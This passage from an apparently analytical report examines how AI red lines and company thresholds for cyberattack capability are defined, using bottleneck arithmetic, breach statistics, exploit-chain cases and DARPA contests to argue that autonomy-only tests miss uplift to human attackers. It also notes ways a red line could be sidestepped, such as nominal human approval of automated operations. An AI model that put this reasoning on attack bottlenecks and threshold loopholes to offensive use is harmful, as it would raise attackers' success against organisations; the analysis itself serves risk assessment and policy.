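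The category still has limits. The code sets no numerical thresholds for "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly", and a model that helped with thousands of crude frauds might fall outside the category. A systemic risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and arise specifically from the most advanced capabilities. If older models could already build the exploit the team needed, a developer could argue that its new model added no such risk.

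The code also doesn't set a limit on how much help is too much. Each company sets its own levels of risk, justifies them and decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. But the code makes it harder to underestimate a model like Model B, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers they are considering. A test in which a beginner asks for an exploit and fails to get one would not show what an expert team could obtain.

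The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool". A company that declines to sign it must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The EU has the broadest definition of the three governments, but whether that leads to stricter limits on Model B depends largely on what each company considers acceptable.

### The 2024 Beijing statement

In the IDAIS statement, scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wrote that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The criminal team's attack is clearly outside that line. For weapons of mass destruction, the scientists chose a different test, whether a system would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design them. In 2025, the World Economic Forum similarly distinguished AI systems that break into computers from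 systems that enable weapons development.

Within its narrow scope, though, the Beijing line is stricter than OpenAI's Critical level or Meta's thresholds for hacking. It doesn't require well-defended targets or new methods, and "serious financial losses" could mean far less than $1 billion. Model A, which can attack only neglected networks, would cross it if those attacks were costly enough. Some real models may already have crossed it, since they have taken over whole networks in AISI's simulations.

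Whether safeguards can keep a model below the line depends on what "able to" means. Good safeguards might be enough if it refers to the product as customers receive it, but filters and monitoring can't bring a model back below the line if it refers to what the model can do with its safeguards switched off. The scientists didn't settle this, but they put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross the lines.

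The statement binds no government or company. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented the statement the next day to senior Chinese officials, who reacted with enthusiasm. That account lists systems that "enable" cyberattacks among those the scientists wanted to prohibit, which is much broader than the line they had agreed. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers show national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines.

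### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisers endorsed no specific red lines and left their content to later negotiation.

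Their cyber example is a ban on the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The word "agents" suggests systems that act on their own, but the organisers also include AI-assisted activity, so the example doesn't depend on full autonomy. Because the ban covers only uncontrolled release, a company could build such an agent and give it to selected defenders without crossing the line, whereas the Beijing statement would rule out the ability itself.

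Experts at a follow-up meeting in December 2025 came closer to naming help for attackers as the problem. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises the closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments and AI companies. They listed "Cyberattack Planning & Execution Uplift" as an unacceptable risk. But the description of that risk concerns autonomous planning and the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, so it is unclear whether they meant to include a model that helps people with one step. The organisers say the proposals do not represent full consensus.

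The participants also warned, when discussing AI systems escaping control, that governments and companies might claim "superficial human oversight" was enough to avoid a red line. The same problem could arise under the Californian and New York laws. An attacker could have a person approve each stage of an automated operation without understanding any of it, and a court would have to decide whether the approval was meaningful.

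Governments are unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. These steps would help defenders but would not settle how much help to an attacker is too much.

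Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on countries to agree on common baselines for advanced models and common ways to test them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards within a year, a timetable that ends almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

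## Threat models: how help with one step changes the whole attack

A threat model describes how an ability could lead to harm, and how likely and how large the harm would be. Even a very simple one shows that an AI model can make attackers many times more successful by helping with a single step, if most of their attacks fail at that step. A rule that counts only autonomous attacks would miss this help. Full autonomy adds a different danger, because it removes the limit that human working time puts on the number of attacks.

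### A hypothetical attack with five steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a skilled team's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these numbers, about 1.3%. The third step is the bottleneck, since the team fails at it 19 times out of 20.

| What changes | Whole attack succeeds | Compared with no help |
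|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | – |
| Step 3 rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 12.6% | 10 times |
| Step 4 rises from 0.5 to 1 | 2.5% | 2 times |
| Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 all rise to 1 | 5% | 4 times |

This team would gain more from a model that got it through the third step half the time than from one that did every other step perfectly. Model B, which only builds exploits for skilled teams, could be the more useful of the two. Yet it would score zero on an end-to-end test if it couldn't do the fourth step by itself. That score would fairly measure Model B's autonomy but would be a very poor guide to what the team could do with its help.

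*Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, calls this problem an "autonomy-first bias". It argues that success rates for whole attacks hide progress on the steps that used to require rare experts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* also recommends measuring bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

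The gain from help with one step depends on how much the steps differ in difficulty. Five steps that each have a 0.42 probability of success also give about 1.3% overall, but making any one of them certain raises the total only to 3.1%. A model would have to help with several steps before such an attack became much easier. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, think that spying and attacks on infrastructure require a broad range of skills, so help with one step may matter less there than in the first example.

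### The limit set by human working time

The best argument for a line at full autonomy is that any work left to people limits how many attacks they can run. Suppose an operation takes a team 100 hours, and a model instantly does all but 20 hours of the work. The team can now run five operations in the time it used to spend on one. In general, if people must still do a fraction *h* of the original hours, automating the rest multiplies their output by at most 1/*h*, or ten times if *h* is 10%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

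The limit rises faster as *h* approaches zero. Cutting the human share from 20% to 10% allows five more operations per 100 hours, while cutting it from 2% to 1% allows 50 more. Only removing the last human step eliminates this limit, leaving operations limited by computing power, money and the supply of targets.

Nobody knows *h* for a typical real attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in a 2025 spying campaign, but that figure can't go into the formula because it is a share of the work, not of the hours.

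The cap also applies only to the output of people who are already attacking. If the remaining human work becomes easy enough for beginners, more people can do it, and total output can grow by well over a factor of 1/*h*.

The gains from more attempts and better odds also multiply. A team that makes 100 attempts a year at the five-step attack succeeds about 1.3 times. If a model raises the third step's probability of success to 0.5, the team succeeds 12.6 times. If a model instead takes over 90% of the working time but doesn't make any step more likely to succeed, the team can make up to 1,000 attempts and again succeed up to 12.6 times. A model that did both would allow up to 126 successes. Even this model would fall below a threshold that required full autonomy, because people would still do a tenth of the original work on each attempt.

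### Where the arithmetic can fail

The tenfold rise assumes that the steps are independent, so that improving the odds at the third step doesn't change the odds at the others. They may not be, because a well-defended target is often hard at several steps. Suppose the team used to get past the third step only at weak targets, where it then had a 0.5 chance at the fourth. With the model's help, it now also gets past the third step at strong targets, where its chance at the fourth is only 0.1. Overall success rises to 3.5%, less than three times the original figure. The tenfold estimate could also be too low, since a model that is good at the third step may help with the fourth.

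Attackers can also try again. If tries at the third step were independent, unnoticed and took little money or time, the team would have a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries without any AI. A low success rate holds attackers back only when each try has a drawback, such as the money or time it takes or the risk of discovery.

Both calculations also hold defences fixed, though defenders can use the same models. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help both sides find flaws, attackers build exploits and software makers write fixes, but to do less to shorten the delay before users install those fixes. They therefore think stronger models would raise the risk from computer worms for between two weeks and three months, unless governments or companies speed up installation. The effect after that is unclear, partly because software makers can use AI to remove flaws from new products before release.

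Finally, the calculations assume a fixed number of targets that are all equally worth attacking. Ten times as many successful attacks might do less than ten times the damage if criminals have already hit the most profitable victims. But cheaper attacks can also add targets. Irregular gives the example of a 50-person software company, which expert attackers now ignore because they have more valuable targets. The company would become worth attacking if an expert-level attack were cheap enough.

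### What each stage costs

Google DeepMind's framework from March 2025 uses the cost of each stage of an attack to find bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with records of other attacks. They selected seven representative types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two kinds of website attack. The sample shows what attackers wanted help with, but not how much the help improved their results.

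To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how much work it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the SolarWinds spying campaign and the NotPetya worm. The experts assumed a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into money and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

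Weaponization, the preparation of the attack's tools, met that test in nine cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance met it in seven and took 19%. Exploitation met it in only four and took about 10%, although many evaluations of AI models concentrate on it.

These shares suggest a much smaller gain than the five-step example does. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average share would cost 64% of what it did before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. This is the 1/*h* formula with money in place of hours. It applies to an attacker who can already carry out every step, like the specialist in the survey. A team that can't build the tools within its budget could carry out an attack it otherwise couldn't, and a survey of costs can't measure that gain.

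The researchers proposed measuring how much a model reduces the cost of getting past each bottleneck, based on the time it saves, its success rate, the skill it replaces and how easily it can repeat the task. They would then combine the savings into one score. They compared this to measuring inflation, with a set of typical attacks in place of a basket of goods.

In their first tests, the researchers gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale and did not give attackers breakthrough abilities. These results are now out of date, since a year later Mythos Preview was completing AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

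The tests also had a weakness that better models don't fix. The model had to finish each challenge by itself within 30 interactions, so it got no credit for work that would have brought a human expert most of the way to a solution. A framework meant to measure savings for attackers relied on tests of what the model could do alone.

### Experts' estimates of uplift

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and tried to estimate the damage in dollars. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to spying by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four numbers:

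- how many attackers there are
- how many attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at several steps, as in the five-step example. The researchers asked for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous step, which deals with part of the independence problem.

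No data connect a model's test scores with attackers' success, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to estimate the numbers for one scenario, a criminal group's ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts considered AI systems that could solve increasingly hard tasks from two hacking tests. For each number, they gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in it, then discussed their answers and revised them. A full set was about 50 estimates per expert. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, reports that this one exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

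For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase in all seven, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. This counts somewhat against the argument from working time, because automation should raise that number most directly. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts would increase the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that attackers lack. But this evidence is weak, since it comes mostly from a language model's guesses, and neither hacking test measured the ability to run many operations at once.

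The human experts' estimates also suggest that an attack's bottlenecks change as AI improves. They estimated that without AI, the ransomware group was held back more by gaining higher privileges on a machine than by spreading to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, spreading was the greater obstacle. The five-step example shows a similar change. SaferAI measures a bottleneck by its share of the attack's total improbability, on a logarithmic scale. When the third step's probability rises to 0.5, its share falls from 68% to 33%, and the fourth step is then just as hard. Further help with the third step can at most double the attack's probability of success. A threshold tied to one named skill could therefore go out of date as models improve.

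These estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the human experts' figure for the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors compound because the four numbers are multiplied together. If each is half its true value, the result is a sixteenth of the true figure.

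In two of the nine scenarios, spying by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models showed AI reducing the expected harm. These exceptions don't show that AI fails to help strong attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute them to the simulated experts, who thought that AI tools would hinder the attackers. Small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large one, and the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages further. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

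### A worm with one hard step

Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI examines data-damaging worms, an attack much closer to the five-step example. These programs spread from computer to computer by themselves and then erase, corrupt or lock files. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", which works on more than ten million systems, needs no action by the victims and gives extensive control. They judge the rest of the work much easier, though still not trivial.

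They then asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one would be willing to. If the results are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅). Multiplying this by the likely damage gives the expected loss.

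With AI help, the expected loss from the first such worm rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year. People also estimated the overall risk directly, without using the formula. Their median estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, and those of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

These figures come from a pilot survey of 17 to 21 people, mostly expert forecasters, with only eight cybersecurity specialists in the first round and four in the second. The scenario assumed that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards, so the figures are estimates of what the ability could do in attackers' hands. The risk would be lower if the company controlled access to the model well.

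In this scenario, people do months of work. A model that gave only this help could reach OpenAI's High threshold but would not meet the conditions for Critical, which require it to work without human intervention. The 1/*h* cap also doesn't limit the worm, even without autonomous AI. Once someone releases it, it spreads as ordinary software, and each new victim takes no more of the attacker's time. A gang that chooses its victims and negotiates a ransom with each one has to spend time on every victim, so the cap matters more for targeted crime.

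### How far to trust the estimates

SaferAI compares its work to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, the first to apply such methods systematically to reactor safety. Critics disputed the study's numbers, but it correctly identified seemingly minor events as a major source of risk, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The comparison is limited because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

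In the comments on SaferAI's summary, one reader argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly instead of step by step, because they could then allow for reactions that multiplying the steps leaves out. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more. SaferAI agreed that assuming fixed defences and behaviour was probably the method's biggest drawback, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. Halstead and Righetti tried both methods and got results of a similar size, which is only modestly reassuring because both relied on the same small group of people.

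Threat models are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting losses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests that a developer could use them to find a step that attackers rarely complete without AI, then test its AI model on that step. They can't establish whether a particular AI model helps attackers complete the step, or how much extra risk a society should accept.

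SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with real incidents. This will be difficult because calculating a success rate requires counting failures, which attackers rarely publish.

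## Records of real attacks: which steps were hard

Breaking into a modern phone or browser often takes several exploits, and few groups can build them. Most recorded break-ins at companies and public bodies began more simply. In two large datasets covering roughly 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw about a third of the time, and some of those flaws already had fixes. Otherwise, they mostly tricked employees, used stolen passwords or took over access that another group had gained. Many attacks therefore don't require building exploits, although it is the bottleneck in some.

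### Exploit chains against phones and browsers

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers combined three flaws to escape Chrome's barriers on some Android phones. The first was in the confined part of Chrome that handles web pages. The second let the attackers run code in the part that handles graphics, and the third was in the phone's graphics driver, which has much wider powers than the browser. The attackers needed the third flaw to get out of the browser.

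Another route needed only two exploits. The first got attackers into the confined part of Chrome, and the second used a flaw in Android itself to go from there to system-level privileges. The number of flaws in a chain therefore depends on the route as well as on the strength of the defences.

Charrier and colleagues, who work for Google's threat intelligence group, analysed several escapes from browser confinement in 2025. Each went through the operating system or hardware underneath rather than a flaw in the confinement itself. Two depended on graphics chips from different makers, so a group targeting both kinds of phone would have needed a separate exploit for each.

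Google counted 15 zero-days that attackers exploited on mobile devices in 2025, up from 9 in 2024. Part of the rise came from longer chains, several of which used three or more flaws to reach one objective. But researchers also recovered complete chains more often, whereas earlier they had sometimes found only one part. Some attackers needed fewer flaws, or just one, because they settled for less access, such as to a single app.

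These cases show which defences the attackers had to beat, but not which exploit took the longest to build. Outsiders rarely learn that, because the builders are usually spies or companies with customers to protect. Still, a team that needs three exploits to take over the phone can't do it with only two. If Model B, the hypothetical exploit builder, supplies the third, the team can take over the phone, even though people built the other two and will run the whole operation.

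### Companies that already sell this help

Some attackers already buy what Model B would provide. Google identified the likely users of 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). It linked 18 of the 42, definitely or probably, to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware. It linked at least 10 to Chinese spying groups and 9 to groups seeking money.

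This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state spying groups. Charrier and colleagues conclude that the vendors have given a wider range of customers access to such attacks than ever before. A customer that could never build a chain can now pay to use one. This is good evidence that supplying the hard step makes other people more dangerous, even without an autonomous attacker. The comparison with Model B is imperfect because the vendors also supply the spyware that runs after the break-in.

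Groups can also get exploits without buying them. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese spying groups have become better at sharing exploits with one another, whereas in the past only the best-resourced groups had zero-day exploits and guarded them closely. A model would therefore help groups with a good supplier least, and would give more help to a competent group that vendors refuse to serve or that can't afford their prices.

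### How long an exploit takes, and what its price measures

The best public figures on development time are old. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public. Once someone had found an exploitable flaw, the median time to develop a fully working exploit was 22 days, and the flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

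The 22 days do not include the search for the flaw. Suppose an expert needs 90 days to find a flaw and 22 to exploit it. A model that made exploit building instant would save only about a fifth of the total. The saving would be much larger for a team that had already found a flaw but had nobody able to exploit it, since that team might otherwise never finish. The 22-day figure also describes the work of specialists, and software makers have added defences since 2016, so it's a poor estimate of what a beginner would have needed then or what an expert needs now.

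A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. An attacker who keeps an exploit secret can spread its cost over years of operations. Saving three weeks of development may matter less to such an attacker than getting an exploit for a target it couldn't reach before.

The prices that brokers and software makers advertise for exploits are not a reliable measure of difficulty. The RAND study found that labour accounts for little of an exploit's price, which mostly reflects its value to the buyer, the lack of supply and other factors. An exploit for a popular phone can be expensive because many agencies want it, even if an expert built it in a few weeks. Advertised prices may also differ from what buyers pay, and sellers have to recover the money they spent on searches that found nothing.

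A fall in price would be equally hard to interpret. If AI allowed many more people to build exploits, competition could push prices down sharply even if each exploit still took almost as long to build. Demand could also keep prices high even if the work became much easier. Price is most useful as a measure of who can buy an exploit. The RAND researchers thought that any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which suggests that well-funded groups could already use money in place of skill in 2017.

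### How intruders got into organisations

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that the Google-owned company spent investigating break-ins in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms, and covers more than 22,000 data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Both describe mainly human attackers. Mandiant says that attackers increasingly used AI, but doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

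The table shows how the intruders first got in, where investigators could tell. Verizon's column leaves out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access. A dash means that the source gives no separate figure.

| First way in | Verizon, all | Mandiant, all | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
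| Phishing, mainly by email | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
| Access gained by another group | – | 10% | 30% | – |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | – | – | 20% | – |
| Malicious or compromised websites | – | 8% | 10% | – |
| Through a supplier | – | 5% | – | 17% |
| Insiders | – | 6% | – | 14% |

Overall, attackers in both datasets most often got in by exploiting a flaw, and in Verizon's the share that did so rose from 20% the year before. Still, about two thirds of the intrusions began in another way. Some of those may have involved an earlier exploit, such as when one group broke in and passed its access to another. But in Mandiant's ransomware cases, the first group most often got in through malicious or compromised websites.

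The limits of a threshold at zero-days are clearest in cloud services. Attackers got in through exploits in only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases, and through phone calls to employees in 23%. One group posed as employees and asked help desks to reset their passwords and change their login checks. A model that made such calls more convincing would help these attackers much more than one that built exploits, and it would not need to find any software flaws.

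The table also understates the importance of passwords, because it records only the first step. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. An intruder who enters through a software flaw may still need an administrator's password to reach anything valuable. Credential abuse as a first step apparently fell from 22% to 13%, but part of that drop occurred because Verizon began to count live deception separately. Without that change, the latest figure would have been 16%.

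### New flaws and known flaws

Two thirds is the least that a threshold at zero-days would miss, because many of the exploited flaws were not new. Verizon examined 991 flaws that attackers had tried to exploit in the past year, all from a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Attackers targeted nearly half of them almost every day. Of that group, 80% dated from before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to fix them.

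Many had not done so. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that Verizon's partners found on their systems in 2025, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. An attacker with an old exploit and a list of neglected machines has plenty of targets. Model A, which runs whole attacks but only against weak networks, would be well suited to attacking them. But Verizon's data on old flaws measure attempts, and attackers may try an exploit every day and rarely succeed.

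New flaws play a bigger role in Mandiant's investigations. The three flaws it encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days when attackers first used them. They affected business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft that gives access to an organisation's finances, operations or internal documents. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released a fix, and six more did so afterwards. For the Microsoft flaw, the figures were at least two before and three after. Each of these two flaws was therefore a zero-day for the first groups that used it and a known vulnerability for the rest.

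Attackers often exploit a flaw before a fix is available. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, or a week before the fix. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can make the mean negative, and the mean leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so attackers may not be a week ahead on a typical flaw.

Not all zero-days are hard to exploit. Of the 90 that Google counted, 43 affected business products, including 21 in security and networking equipment. Charrier and colleagues say some common flaws in this equipment let attackers run code reliably without the complex methods that browser attacks often need. They attribute many of these flaws to basic failures, such as not checking what users send to the device. The term "zero-day" therefore covers both one of the many flaws an attacker must combine to break into a phone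 and a simple mistake in the equipment that connects an office to the internet.

A model could meet a threshold that treats zero-days as a sign of rare skill by finding simple new flaws in office equipment, yet still be unable to break a browser. OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's second threshold deal with this by requiring well-defended or well-secured software. But that requirement also excludes simple equipment flaws that can give an intruder broad access to a company's network.

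### Dividing the work after the break-in

Many criminals carry out only part of an attack. One group breaks into as many organisations as it can, then sells or passes on the access to another group that steals or locks the data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the groups now coordinate directly. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the second can start whenever it likes.

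A model that did only one stage well could replace one supplier in this arrangement. It wouldn't need to choose victims, stay hidden or negotiate a ransom, because others already specialise in those tasks. To pass a test of running the whole chain alone, a model would need an ability that many successful criminals may not have.

The work after a break-in depends on the attackers' aims. In ransomware cases, the median time between the intrusion and its discovery was 9 days, and the attackers often revealed themselves by demanding money. In spying cases, the median was 122 days. Staying hidden is a much larger part of a spying operation, so a spy with an excellent exploit can still fail by being discovered. These figures measure how long intruders were present, not how many hours they worked, so they can't show how much labour a model would save.

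Ransomware groups also have trouble getting paid. Verizon found that 69% of victims refused, and the median payment was $139,875. In the multiplication example, payment would be a step that succeeds less than a third of the time, and a better exploit would barely improve those odds. Criminals currently seem to have limited use for zero-days. Google knew of only two that were used in operations that ended in ransomware in 2025, although Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches.

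Counts of flaws can mislead, however, because attackers can use one flaw against many organisations. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software for weeks before a fix appeared, then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. An attack can also be serious without making the attackers rich. Verizon cites an estimate that the British retailer Marks & Spencer lost £300 million after a ransomware attack in April 2025. That is still far below the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

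### What the datasets leave out

The records mostly leave out failed attacks, so the shares in the table can't show how hard each way in was. Suppose criminals send phishing messages to 1,000 companies and get into 10, while a skilled group tries to exploit a flaw at 20 companies and gets into 10. Each method accounts for half of the break-ins, but phishing worked 1% of the time and exploiting the flaw worked 50% of the time. A way in may be common because it is easy or because attackers try it more often.

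The records also omit undetected attacks. Google counts only zero-days that someone has detected and disclosed, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that this count misses many attacks on networking equipment, which usually can't run standard monitoring software. Browser zero-days fell to less than 10% of the total. They think this is because browser defences have improved, but also because attackers now hide their work better, so the fall may partly reflect undetected attacks.

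Even when an intrusion is detected, investigators may not be able to tell how it began. Mandiant found that intruders using a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of how an intrusion started is gone by the time they discover it. Mandiant's percentages leave out cases where the way in was not identified. Skilled and quiet groups probably account for a large share of those cases, and these groups are also the most likely to use new exploits.

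Extortion, by contrast, is easy to see, because attackers who want a ransom have to tell the victim. Many also publish their victims' names, which Verizon collects in bulk. Some of these claims are false, since criminals repost old thefts or invent new ones to improve their reputations. The datasets therefore probably give too much weight to highly visible crime and too little to spying. Exploits may matter more across all attacks than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

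### Which attackers would gain from help with exploits

Capable groups that attack phones and browsers would gain the most from a model that builds new exploits. They can already choose a target, deliver the attack and use the access, but the lack of an exploit can stop them completely. Past spyware sales suggest that supplying such exploits increases the number of dangerous attackers, mainly by adding customers who have money and a use for the access.

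A threshold at new exploits would miss most of the recorded ways attackers broke into ordinary organisations. It may miss a smaller share of the harm, because a single zero-day in widely used software can affect many victims. Neither dataset totals the losses from each method of entry, so a government can't use them to calculate how much damage such a threshold would prevent.

Help with exploiting known flaws falls between these two cases. Verizon found that 60–70% of the catalogued flaws on organisations' systems were still open a week after detection, and 35% were still open after four weeks in 2025. If a model let a group finish an exploit in one week instead of four, the group would find almost twice as many open flaws, though not all of them would be reachable from the internet and other attackers might have got there first. Such a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold if speeding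 up this one step removed a bottleneck, but not Critical, because the flaws were already known and people still chose the targets and ran the attacks.

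## Competitions between automated systems: what machines did alone

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has held two contests for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In 2016, seven systems also attacked one another, but only on a simplified operating system running programs written for the contest. In 2025, seven newer systems worked on real software for almost six days, but they didn't have to build exploits. So neither contest shows a machine finding and exploiting flaws in real software by itself. The 2025 contest does show that a system can be much better at the separate tasks than at working alone for days. One system proved almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, largely because of a bug in how it submitted its patches.

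### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

Hackers have long competed in capture-the-flag tournaments, where teams attack one another's software and protect their own. DARPA wanted to know whether computers could do the same. Brumley (2018), whose team built the winning system, recalls that more than 100 US groups registered. DARPA cut them to seven for the final. Their cyber-reasoning systems played 96 rounds in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted about nine hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

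Each system received programs that contained flaws and had to patch its own copies while sending its rivals inputs that broke theirs. Musca explains in a student presentation that a proof of vulnerability in this contest had to compromise the rival's program. That made it closer to an exploit than to a simple crash. The systems also had to keep their own programs running, because the organisers multiplied each score by availability. A clumsy patch could therefore lose a team more points than the attack it prevented would have.

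Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize in 2016 with 270,042 points. According to Communications of the ACM, the gap between first and last was less than 11%. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, analysed the raw data and found that the winning system did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, nearly a third of the contest, because it took too long to receive data.

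Mayhem then became the first machine to enter the human tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference held the same week. It came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to the final scores from the organisers, LegitBS (2016). But the team in 14th place was less than 2% ahead, and Musca notes that Mayhem led some of the human teams at times. The human teams were among the best in the world, so Mayhem was already a strong player if it could nearly match the weakest of them.

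The setting limits what can be concluded from this. The operating system allowed programs to make only seven kinds of request, known as system calls, while an ordinary operating system allows hundreds. The human teams also had to adopt the machines' format so that Mayhem could take part, and LegitBS called the game a drastic departure from earlier years. Competitors didn't have to choose a victim, get into a network or stay hidden. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, regarded it as only a first step towards automated defence.

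Even so, Mayhem and its rivals found flaws and built working attacks with no human help, which is autonomous exploitation in the narrow sense. A contest machine would therefore have crossed a red line defined only in those terms in 2016. This is why the wording about hardened, real-world targets in rules such as OpenAI's Critical level matters a great deal.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and what it rewarded

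DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and added language models. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team, two other finalist teams and the company that organised the contest, so they had unusually good access to the data but were not independent of the contest.

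The final lasted around 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams couldn't touch their systems after starting them. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching software, points out that any one failure could stop a whole system.

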